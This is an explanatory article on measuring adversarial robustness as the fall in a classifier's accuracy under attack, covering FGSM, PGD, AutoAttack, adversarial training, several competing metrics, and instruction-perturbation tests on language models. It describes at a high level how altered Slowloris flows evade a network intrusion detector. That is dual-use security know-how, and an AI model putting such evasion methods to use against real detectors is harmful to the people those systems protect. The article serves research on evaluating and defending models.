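# Adversarial attack severity: measuring robustness by the fall in accuracy under attack

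## What is measured when a model is attacked

Adversarial attack severity is the amount by which a machine-learning model's accuracy falls when an attacker alters its inputs to make it err. If a model labels 95 out of 100 photographs correctly, but only 40 after an attacker alters them, the severity of that attack on that model is 55 percentage points. The name is not standard. Researchers also call this quantity accuracy drop or robustness gap, or resilience gap in work on language models. When they divide the fall by the starting accuracy, they call the result performance drop rate. Some researchers use "severity" for other things, but here it means the fall in accuracy unless stated otherwise.

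The attacks considered here take place after training, when the attacker changes the model's inputs but not the model itself. *Testing the limits* (Zarras, 2025) calls these evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In a neural network, the input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, and the output is a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the loss, a quantity that is large when the correct class gets a low score. Developers then measure the network's performance on a test set of inputs that have known correct labels and were kept out of training. Research in this field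 often uses three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it, although a person would still give it the original label. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. People can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the altered picture a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

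A change this faint can matter because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues give the argument for a linear model, which multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If every value shifts by ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect grows with the number of values, even though no single value moves by more than ε. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, and ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the total rises by 196m. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before this attack and 99% after it. It is less settled whether deep networks fail for the same reason. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples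 become easier to build as image resolution rises, but they leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

An intrusion detector classifies network flows. A flow is the record of one connection between two machines, including its length, the number and size of its packets, and their timing. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) altered a flow from Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by opening many connections and holding them for as long as possible. Its method stretched the connection from about 109 seconds to 119, widened the average gap between packets from 13.6 seconds to 19.4, and roughly halved the packet rate, but left the port and protocol unchanged. The altered record still describes a plausible, slower Slowloris connection. A method built for images, run on the same flow, produced a record that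 might fool the classifier but that no attacker could send. It assigned the connection to two destination ports at once and added a flag that closes the connection, which defeats the purpose of Slowloris.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions of a successful attack: the prediction changes, it differs from the true label of the altered input, or it differs from the true label of the original input. For an accurate classifier and small alterations, these definitions nearly coincide. They differ on inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any alteration, so the choice of definition affects how many attacks count as successful.

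### The threat model

An attacker with no limits can defeat any classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same flat grey. Accuracy under attack should therefore be reported with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness without knowing which attacks it covers.

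An attacker may want the model to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In security work, usually only one kind of error helps the attacker. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) tests only for malicious traffic that the model classifies as benign, because an intruder gains nothing when harmless traffic sets off an alarm.

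Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value. With query access only, the attacker submits inputs and sees the scores, or just the labels, that the model returns. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and tries them on the real target, which often works because models for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following the rule in cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. Vitorino and colleagues object that white-box access is highly unlikely against an intrusion detector, which its owners develop privately. Both positions are sound,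 because white-box tests look for the worst that could happen, while tests with limited access show what a plausible intruder could do.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) shows how much the fall in detection depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A small convolutional network detected 99.9% of unmodified malicious flows. Detection fell to 96.7% under random changes of a fixed size, 75.8% under changes transferred from a substitute model, and 22.0% under changes computed with full access to the network. A query attack lowered it slightly further, to 18.7%, although less knowledge should not make an attack stronger. The query attack ran on a smaller sample and the margins of error overlap, so the last two results are best treated as a tie.

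The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, so its meaning depends on how change is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains the three usual distances. L0 counts how many pixels differ, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images when each is treated as a list of numbers, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Under L∞, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. A common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of a colour value. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these distances matches human perception exactly.

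In Zaro's network traffic experiment, the attacker could change 42 of 82 features, broadly those that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends and when, but could not change the server's replies. On the experiment's logarithmic scale, a budget of ε = 0.2 lets a typical feature roughly double, and ε = 0.5 allows a fivefold change. Under the full-access attack, detection fell to 22.0% at ε = 0.5, which Zaro regards as a stress test rather than a realistic intruder, but was 97.0% at ε = 0.2. An ε of 0.3 for handwritten digits can't be meaningfully compared with an ε of 0.2 for network flows, because the two are in different units.

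### The attacks that recur

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the attack behind the panda. It computes the gradient once and moves every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the result back inside the budget whenever it strays out. PGD is the stronger of the two. Carlini and Wagner note that Goodfellow's group designed FGSM for speed, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only test.

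Minimum-distance attacks instead look for the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted label. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed as a way to quantify robustness, treats the boundaries between classes as locally flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the prediction changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs a slower optimisation that weighs the size of the change against progress towards the wrong label. Both attacks produce a distance, which can be converted into an accuracy by fixing a budget and counting the inputs for which the attack found no successful change within it. Without a budget, the fall in accuracy can be surprisingly large. Zarras reports that VGG11, a network with 96% accuracy on MNIST, lost 4 points under FGSM and 93 under DeepFool, but DeepFool had no cap on distance.

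*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, a minimum-distance attack, and a query attack that uses random search instead of gradients. The model fails on an input if any of the four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack was designed to leave the tester nothing to tune, because careless tuning had made many defences look more robust than they were. On 49 models from published defence papers, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the accuracy was more than ten points lower.

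### Adversarial training

Most work on defences starts from adversarial training. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current version of the model, then adjusts its parameters so that it gives the altered inputs their original, correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that increases the loss the most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the changed inputs.

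Goodfellow's group trained a network on an equal mix of clean MNIST digits and digits altered with FGSM, which cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget is large, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to handle only that narrow set and have no defense against PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack. The same kind of network with ordinary training reaches 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

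Some results look far better than this. Vitorino and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on data that included one altered copy of each malicious flow. Its accuracy on malicious flows stayed at 99.91% through fifty rounds of attack, while that of an ordinarily trained forest started above 99% and fell by about 33 percentage points in the first round. However, they tested the forest with the same attack method they had used to produce the altered training examples. Carlini and colleagues warn that this practice tends to overestimate robustness, and they call instead for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

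A weak attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, on ImageNet classifiers. Its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was a model with a defence from 2020. The defence helped, but the 2.17% reflects the limits of transfer attacks as much as the model's robustness.

### Two accuracies on one test set

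Clean accuracy, A0, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack, A1, is the share of the same inputs that it classifies correctly after a specified attack has altered them. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group with a budget of 8/255. Out of 10,000 test images, the model classified 8,714 correctly when they were clean and 4,404 under attack, a fall of 4,310. The 1,286 images that it misclassified when clean count as wrong in both measurements and did not need to be attacked.

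Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often run them on a sample. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet, and Zaro ran the query attack on 2,253 flows but the gradient attacks on 14,642. An A1 measured on a sample should be compared with an A0 from the same sample. When two models are tested on the same original inputs under the same attack rules, the altered inputs usually still differ, because the attacker fits the changes to each model's weaknesses.

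Papers also often call A1 "robust accuracy", which strictly means the share of inputs that a model gets right under every alteration the threat model allows. Djilani and colleagues stress that this share generally can't be computed exactly, and that an attack gives only an upper bound on it. If the attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed.

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained shows how loose the bound can be. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. It scored 86.0% under PGD examples transferred from an undefended copy of the network, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD with full access, with the same budget in both tests. Its accuracy therefore fell by 1.3 or 41.5 points, depending on the attacker's access to the network.

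## How the fall in accuracy is computed

For example, a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right before an attacker alters all 1,000. After the attack, it still gets 600 of those 900 right and gets the other 300 wrong. Of the 100 inputs it first got wrong, it still gets 80 wrong but gets 20 right, because the alteration happened to push them across a decision boundary into the correct class.

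| | Right under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Wrong when clean | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Researchers reduce clean accuracy (A0) and accuracy under attack (A1) to a single number in at least four ways. When A0 is 0.90 and A1 is 0.62, these methods give values from 0.28 to 0.38.

### Four measures of the same attack

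The absolute fall, A0 − A1, is 0.28, or 28 percentage points. This is severity (S) in its plain sense. It also equals the number of inputs lost minus the number gained, divided by the size of the test set, which is (300 − 20)/1,000. Readers can calculate it from two published accuracies without knowing which inputs went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The relative fall is that difference divided by clean accuracy, 0.28/0.90 = 0.311, so the classifier has lost 31% of its original accuracy. "Accuracy fell by 30%" could mean a drop from 90% to 60% (absolute) or to 63% (relative), so a careful report gives the absolute fall in percentage points.

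In its most common form for classifiers, the attack success rate is the fraction of initially correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Here that is 300 out of 900, or 0.333. The tester needs a record of the classifier's result on each input before and after the attack, because the two accuracies alone don't determine the rate.

The error under attack is 1 − A1, or 0.38. It counts the 300 inputs that the attack changed from right to wrong and the 80 that were wrong both before and under attack. This classifier would have an error of 0.10 even if the attack changed nothing, so readers need the clean accuracy to tell how much damage the attack did. Carlini and colleagues treat failure to report clean accuracy as one of the flaws that can invalidate a robustness claim.

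| Measure | Computation | Value | Possible range when A0 = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute fall | 0.90 − 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.10 to 0.90 |
| Relative fall | 0.28 / 0.90 | 0.311 | −0.111 to 1 |
| Attack success rate | 300 / 900 | 0.333 | 0 to 1 |
| Error under attack | 1 − 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 to 1 |

Error under attack is the measure most closely tied to theory. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define adversarial risk as the probability that a randomly drawn input has an adversarial example within a given distance. If an adversarial example is any input within that distance that the classifier labels differently from the original's true class, an input misclassified before the attack also counts towards the risk, because it is at distance zero from itself. The measured error under attack then estimates this risk, but the estimate is usually too low because A1 is only an upper bound on robust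 accuracy.

### The names in print

Papers rarely use the same names for these numbers. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, write that researchers usually measure robustness by the "accuracy gap" before and after an attack. This gap is the absolute fall in accuracy, so a larger gap means lower robustness. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses "accuracy degradation" for the drop that poisoning causes. Both numbers come from the same subtraction, but a poisoning test compares two models, one trained on clean data and one on corrupted data, while an evasion test compares one model's answers on original and attacked inputs.

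The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) defines robustness as a model's utility on manipulated data divided by its utility on the original data, so a higher score means a more robust model. Utility can be accuracy or any other measure the user cares about. With accuracy, the example gives 0.62/0.90 = 0.689, which is one minus the relative fall.

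In work on intrusion detection, Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) introduced a metric called "attack severity" in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*. The score is near 0 for a weak attack and near 1 for a strong one. They trained three kinds of classifier to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and then slightly raised the duration, byte count and packet count of the malicious flows. The share of malicious flows that the classifiers detected dropped to about a third of its original level, a relative fall of about 0.67. The absolute fall depends on the original detection rate. The group also used the score for poisoning attacks, so readers have to check which kind of attack a reported severity describes.

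### When the relative fall equals the success rate

In the example the relative fall is 0.311 and the success rate is 0.333. Both have 900 in the denominator, and the whole difference comes from the 20 inputs that the attack put right. Write R for the number of inputs right when clean, L for the number lost under attack and G for the number gained. Then:

success rate = L / R

relative fall = (L − G) / R

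The two are equal exactly when G is zero, that is, when no wrong input turns right.

Many testers make sure of this by leaving the wrong inputs alone, as Croce and Hein did with the CIFAR-10 model. For tests of this kind, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues derive accuracy under attack from the other two figures:

A1 = A0 × (1 − success rate)

If the tester in the example had worked this way, the 20 lucky inputs would have stayed wrong. A1 would be 0.90 × 0.667 = 0.60, the absolute fall would be 0.30, and the relative fall and success rate would both be 0.333. When G is zero, any two of the figures determine the rest, which helps when a paper reports a success rate but omits one of the accuracies. In the original table, where G is 20, this shortcut would overstate the absolute fall by two percentage points.

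Leaving wrong inputs alone also models an attacker more realistically, because someone who wants errors has no reason to change an input that the classifier already gets wrong. The 20 gains in the table raise accuracy under attack only because the attacker changed such inputs. Gains are harder to avoid when the altered inputs were made in advance, as in a transfer attack or a fixed file of adversarial examples, because whoever made them did not know which inputs this classifier would get wrong.

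The formula for A1 also shows why some researchers prefer the success rate to accuracy under attack. Suppose two classifiers have clean accuracies of 0.90 and 0.60, and an attack makes each misclassify a third of the inputs it had classified correctly. Their accuracies fall to 0.60 and 0.40. The first looks much more robust by accuracy under attack, although the attack succeeded equally often on both. Djilani and colleagues compare defended image classifiers by success rate because, they argue, robust accuracy reflects a model's initial performance as much as its resistance.

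Djilani's group define the success rate differently from the table. They count every input whose predicted class changes, whether or not the first prediction was right. In the example, that includes the 300 losses, the 20 gains, and any of the remaining 80 inputs that moved from one wrong class to another, so the rate lies between 0.32 and 0.40. This is a reasonable measure of how easily an attack changes predictions, but it counts a corrected mistake as a success for the attacker. It also only partly removes the influence of clean accuracy, because it still includes inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. Djilani's group note that their rate equals one minus robust accuracy for a model that makes no errors on clean inputs. For real classifiers, the two differ more as clean accuracy drops.

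A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier gives the label that the attacker wanted. If 200 of the 300 lost inputs received that label, the targeted success rate would be 200/900, or 0.222. The other 100 inputs are errors for the classifier but failures for the attacker, so the success rate is lower than the relative fall, which cannot happen in the untargeted case.

A defence that can refuse to answer complicates the count further. *BUZz* (2019) describes a defence for image classifiers that may output a special "adversarial" label in place of a class. An attack succeeds only if the output is neither the correct class nor this label, and the defence's accuracy is one minus the success rate. Suppose such a defence flagged 120 of the 300 lost inputs. The success rate over the 900 would drop to 180/900, or 0.20, and the defence's accuracy would be 0.80, but users would receive the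 right class for only 600 of the 900. Whether a refusal is as good as a right answer depends on whether someone can check the flagged input in time, as a clerk can with a cheque at a bank but no one can with a road sign seen by a moving car.

### Why divide by clean accuracy

The relative fall got its best-known name from research on language models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, tested how much worse such models do when someone alters the instruction that tells them what to do. The alterations included typos, synonyms and irrelevant sentences added at the end. A single instruction such as "classify this review as positive or negative" serves a whole set of test samples, so one damaged instruction can spoil all the answers. For each instruction they computed the performance drop rate:

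performance drop rate = 1 − (score with the altered instruction / score with the original)

When the score is accuracy, this is 1 − A1/A0, the relative fall under another name.

The benchmark divides the fall in score by the score before the attack because its baselines vary so much. It covers 13 datasets, which are not all scored the same way. Classification tasks use accuracy, reading comprehension uses F1 (a combination of precision and recall), and translation uses BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference version. A drop of five BLEU points is not comparable to a drop of five accuracy points. Even within one metric, a ten-point fall is a ninth of the performance of a model that starts at 90% and half the performance of one that starts at 20%. The ratio puts all of these falls on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means total loss.

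The ratio does not correct for guessing. The classification tasks in the benchmark have between two and four classes. If an altered instruction reduced a model with 90% accuracy to random guessing, the model would still score about 50% on a two-class task and 25% on a four-class task. The drop rates would be 0.44 and 0.72, even though the model would be guessing in both cases. This limit matters a good deal for attacks that merely confuse a model, but less for deliberate attacks on individual inputs, which can push accuracy below the guessing level.

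Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, applied the drop rate only to classification accuracy. They tested two language models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, on three datasets. Replacing words in the instructions gave an average drop rate of 0.174, and editing single characters gave 0.077. Their most effective remedy was to fine-tune the model to repair an altered instruction, repeatedly if necessary, before carrying it out. This lowered the rates to 0.072 and 0.030.

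The reported 59.2% improvement in drop rate is a relative change in a relative change. Averaged over the two kinds of edit, the drop rate fell from about 0.126 to about 0.051, so the models kept roughly 95% of their clean accuracy with the remedy and 87% without it. These ratios can be compared fairly because the remedies hardly altered accuracy on undamaged instructions, which leaves the baseline nearly the same. When a defence does change clean accuracy, both the numerator and the denominator change, and drop rates are much harder to compare.

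### Two objections to the drop rate

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied harmless changes to a question, such as changed capitalization, a missing question mark or a paraphrase. They object that the drop rate is undefined when the original score is zero and the later score is not, because the formula then divides by zero. They also object that it gives unequal weight to rises and falls of the same size. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop rate of 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has a drop rate of 1 − 0.8/0.1 = −7, so the rise counts eight times as much as the fall in an average.

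The first problem, an original score of 0, is common in the experiments by Ackerman's group because they score each question separately. They asked Meta's Llama 2 whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, and it wrongly answered yes. It answered correctly when they put the question in capitals or dropped the question mark, but wrongly for three other variants. The original score is 0 and the average over the variants is 0.4, so the drop rate is undefined because it divides by the original score. Ackerman's group point out that leaving such questions out of the average biases the result, since they are the ones on which the model improved.

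In the worked example, the drop rate for a single input is 1 for the 300 inputs that went from right to wrong and 0 for the 600 that stayed right. It is also 0 for the 80 that stayed wrong, because Ackerman's group add a rule that sets it to 0 when both scores are zero. It is undefined for the 20 that went from wrong to right. The average over the other 980 inputs is 300/980, or 0.306, compared with 0.311 for the test set as a whole. If the tester also excluded the 80 inputs that stayed wrong, the average would be 300/900, which is the attack success rate.

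Neither objection matters much when the drop rate is computed for a good classifier over a whole test set. Zhu and colleagues add up the scores across a dataset before dividing, so their formula is undefined only if the model gets every clean input wrong. With a clean accuracy of 0.90, the relative fall can't go below −0.111, so a rise in accuracy under attack can distort an average only a little. The objections matter more when clean accuracy is low or when the tester computes a separate ratio for each input.

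### Cohen's h

As an alternative, Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen devised for comparing two proportions. It converts each proportion into an angle and subtracts:

h = 2 arcsin √A1 − 2 arcsin √A0

The measure h is the angle for accuracy under attack minus the angle for the original accuracy, so a fall gives a negative number, the opposite of the sign convention for S. It runs from −π to π, and dividing by π normalises it to run from −1 to 1. For a fall from 0.8 to 0.1, the original and attacked angles are 2.214 and 0.644, and h is −1.571, or −0.5 when normalised. For a rise from 0.1 to 0.8, h is +1.571, or +0.5. Unlike the drop rate, h gives falls and rises equal weight and can be computed when the original score is zero. The question about derivatives, which went from 0 to 0.4, has an h of 1.369. For the worked example, from 0.90 to 0.62,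 h is −0.685, or −0.218 when normalised.

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1. For the same fall of five percentage points, h is −0.29 from 0.99 to 0.94 but only −0.10 from 0.55 to 0.50. This difference makes some sense, because the first fall multiplies the classifier's errors by six and the second raises them by a ninth. The statistical reason for the stretching is that a proportion measured on a sample varies less by chance when it is close to 0 or 1, so the same difference there is stronger evidence of a real change.

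Cohen also suggested rules of thumb for h: 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Ackerman's group considers these an advantage over the drop rate, which has no such thresholds. But Cohen had the behavioural sciences in mind, and the thresholds aren't tied to the harm an attacker can do. A "small" change in a malware filter's accuracy may let through thousands of infected files. Another drawback of h is that few readers can convert a value such as −0.685 into a number of lost inputs.

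When the tester scores each input as right or wrong, much of the difference between h and the simple fall disappears. With one altered version of each input, the normalised h is −1 if the answer goes from right to wrong, +1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 if it stays right or stays wrong. In the worked example, the average h is (20 − 300)/1,000 = −0.28, which is the absolute fall with the sign reversed. The average absolute value of h is 320/1,000 = 0.32, the share of inputs that changed in either direction.

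The second average is more useful. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 70B scored 0.37 on the original wording and 0.33 on the changed wordings. The average normalised h was −0.04, as small as the fall, but its average size, ignoring sign, was 0.15. Many answers had changed and most of the changes cancelled out, so a tester who looked only at the fall would have concluded that wording barely affected the model.

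### When accuracy rises under attack

The absolute and relative falls are negative when the model does better on the altered inputs than on the clean ones. Suppose the attack in the example had turned only 10 correct inputs wrong and 20 wrong inputs right. Accuracy would rise from 0.90 to 0.91, for an absolute fall of −0.01 and a relative fall of −0.011. The success rate would still be positive, at 10/900, so some inputs may still be vulnerable even when the fall is negative.

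Accuracy sometimes rises under attack, which makes the fall negative. The Software Engineering Institute allowed for such cases in 2017 as "occasional fortuitous exceptions" to the rule that manipulation lowers utility. Some of them are due to chance. If an attack on 1,000 inputs makes 10 correct predictions wrong and 20 wrong predictions correct, the fall is −0.01, with a standard error of about 0.0055. That is less than two standard errors from zero, so the rise in accuracy may be due to chance.

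A larger negative value usually indicates a fault in the test. An attack that is fitted to the model and skips inputs the model already gets wrong can't correct any mistakes, so its severity can't fall below zero. Severity can be negative only when the alterations were chosen without regard to this model's mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, for example, GPT-4 had a drop rate of −0.03 on one language-inference dataset. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so they tested it with instructions built to mislead ChatGPT.

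They got much stranger figures when they tested Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on instructions built against another model. For one word-replacement attack built against the model T5, the average drop rate on Vicuna was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken at face value, this means the attack more than doubled Vicuna's performance. But no drop rate can exceed 1, so an average and spread like these require at least one value below −13. For that value, accuracy with the altered instruction was at least 14 times the original accuracy, which must therefore have been about 7% or less. Blind guessing would score 25% or more on the benchmark's classification tasks, so Vicuna was probably giving answers that were not valid labels, and the altered wording brought some of them back into the expected form. The −1.39 comes mostly from dividing by very small original accuracies,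 which is the weakness that Ackerman's group object to. A language model's resilience gap can also be negative because of how testers judge an acceptable answer.

Label leaking is a well-known case in which an image classifier's accuracy rises under attack. In the mid-2010s, researchers who trained networks on FGSM examples found that some of these networks scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and because it takes only one step, the pattern it adds to an image is simple and depends on the label in a regular way. A network trained on enough of these patterns, each paired with the correct label, can learn to recognise the label from the pattern and rely less on the picture. FGSM images made with the correct labels at test time contain the same kind of pattern, which raises accuracy above its clean level.

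The negative severity in that case does not show that the network is robust. A real attacker has no reason to encode the correct label in the image, and PGD produces more varied patterns, from which the network has not learned to infer the label. One remedy is to compute the gradient with the model's predicted label instead of the true one. The added pattern then no longer reveals the correct label when the model's original prediction is wrong.

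## Other quantities that are called severity

The measures so far all count right and wrong answers before and after an attack. In the worked example, the attacker turned 300 correct answers wrong. That count is the same whether the attacker had to change the inputs a lot or barely at all, and whether the classifier mistook a dog for another breed or for a truck. Some researchers use "severity" for these other aspects of a failure. Their measures of severity are not falls in accuracy, and for some of them a smaller number means a worse failure.

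### Distance to the nearest adversarial example

Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, define two statistics that both start from the pointwise robustness of an input, ρ. This is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes. They use the L∞ distance, so ρ is the smallest budget at which some allowed change alters the label. For a chosen budget ε:

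adversarial frequency = share of inputs with ρ ≤ ε

adversarial severity = average of ρ over the inputs with ρ ≤ ε

Suppose a classifier has ρ values of 2, 4, 6, 30 and 40 steps for five images, on the 255-step brightness scale, and ε is 20. Three of the five values are below ε, so the frequency is 0.6, and the severity is the average of those three, 4 steps. If a second classifier had values of 17, 18 and 19 for the first three images and the same values for the other two, its frequency would also be 0.6, but its severity would be 18. The second classifier is better because an attacker has to change the images much more.

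Frequency is closer to the fall in accuracy, but it differs because Bastani and colleagues count any changed prediction, even if the original one was wrong. Djilani's group do the same in their success rate.

Adversarial severity is easy to misread because a smaller value is worse. The wording adds to the confusion, since Bastani's group use "low adversarial severity" to describe a network whose failures are mild and whose severity value is therefore large.

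In their CIFAR-10 experiment, with ε at 20 steps, a network with 91.3% clean accuracy had an adversarial frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 steps. After further training on adversarial examples, the frequency was 59.6% and the severity was 3.88 steps. An attacker with the full budget could still change the label of almost as many images, but needed changes about 38% larger on average. A test of accuracy at 20 steps would have missed most of this improvement.

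On MNIST, the same kind of training improved the frequency from 7.15% to 5.03% but slightly worsened the severity, from 12.4 steps to 11.7. The average can worsen even if no image becomes easier to attack. On 10,000 test digits, the number of vulnerable images dropped from 715 to 503. If those 503 had kept their old distances, the 212 that were no longer vulnerable would have had an average distance of about 14 steps before training. Training would have moved these milder cases beyond the limit and left the worse ones in the average. Bastani and colleagues therefore treat frequency as the more important statistic and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

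Adversarial severity also needs a different kind of attack from FGSM, because every adversarial example FGSM finds lies at distance ε. Finding the exact nearest example is too slow for a network of realistic size, so Bastani and colleagues search only the region around each image where the network is linear. The search may miss a closer example elsewhere, which makes the estimated distance too large and the estimated frequency too low.

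A weak attack always understates the fall in accuracy, but it can make adversarial severity look better or worse than it is, because it overstates the distance for some images and leaves others out of the average. On the original MNIST network, an older search method found a frequency of 1.32%, compared with 7.15% for the new one, yet gave the worse severity, 11.9 steps against 12.4. Frequencies at every budget up to ε would determine the severity exactly, so a curve of accuracy against budget holds much of the same information.

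### Averaging over every input

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, credit adversarial severity to Bastani's group but describe it as the expected minimum distance over all inputs, without the condition ρ ≤ ε. They consider it an advantage that this measure doesn't depend on a budget. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, keep the condition and list averages over all inputs under other names.

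The condition can decide which of two classifiers looks worse. Suppose each is tested on ten images with a budget of 20 steps:

| | Distances to the nearest adversarial example | Frequency | Average over vulnerable images | Average over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 5 steps for two images, 50 for eight | 0.2 | 5 | 41 |
| Classifier B | 15 steps for eight images, 50 for two | 0.8 | 15 | 22 |

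A has the worse severity when the average covers only vulnerable images, because its few vulnerable images need only tiny changes. When the average covers all images, B has the worse severity because most of its images are vulnerable. The average over all images combines how often an attacker can succeed with how small a change is enough.

The overall average also rises when safe images gain extra distance, even though this makes no difference within the budget. If A's eight safe images moved from 50 steps to 100, its overall average would rise from 41 to 81, but the two weak images would be as exposed as before. Bastani and colleagues included the condition for this reason, arguing that once an image is safe at ε, its extra margin doesn't matter. That is reasonable if ε is a real limit on the attacker, but less so if the tester chose it by convention.

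### How wrong the answer is

Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, measure the distance between the wrong label and the right one. They arrange the classes in a tree and find the lowest branch point that the two labels share. The height of that point is the size of the mistake:

average mistake = total height of the shared branch points / number of misclassified inputs

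Consider a tree with breeds at the bottom, then kinds of animal or vehicle, then the two groups "animal" and "vehicle", and a single root at the top. If a classifier labels a terrier as a spaniel, the mistake has size 1, because the two breeds meet one level up, at "dog". Labelling the terrier as a Siamese cat is a mistake of size 2, because the labels meet at "animal", and labelling it as a truck is a mistake of size 3, because they meet only at the root. An attack that makes the classifier label ten terriers as spaniels causes the same fall in accuracy as one that makes it label them as trucks, but the average size of the mistakes is 1 for the first attack and 3 for the second.

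Jeanneret and colleagues used photographs of 1,010 species, arranged by biological descent in an eight-level tree. PGD lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 29.64% to 11.07%, so the attack's severity, measured as the fall in accuracy, was 18.57 points. The average severity of the network's mistakes, measured on this tree, was 3.25 both before and after the attack.

That steady average should be interpreted carefully because it covers all errors, and the network already misclassified about 70% of the clean photographs. Only about a fifth of the errors after the attack were new. PGD made the network err more often, but the new errors must have been about as bad as the old ones, averaging close to 3.25, or the overall average would have shifted.

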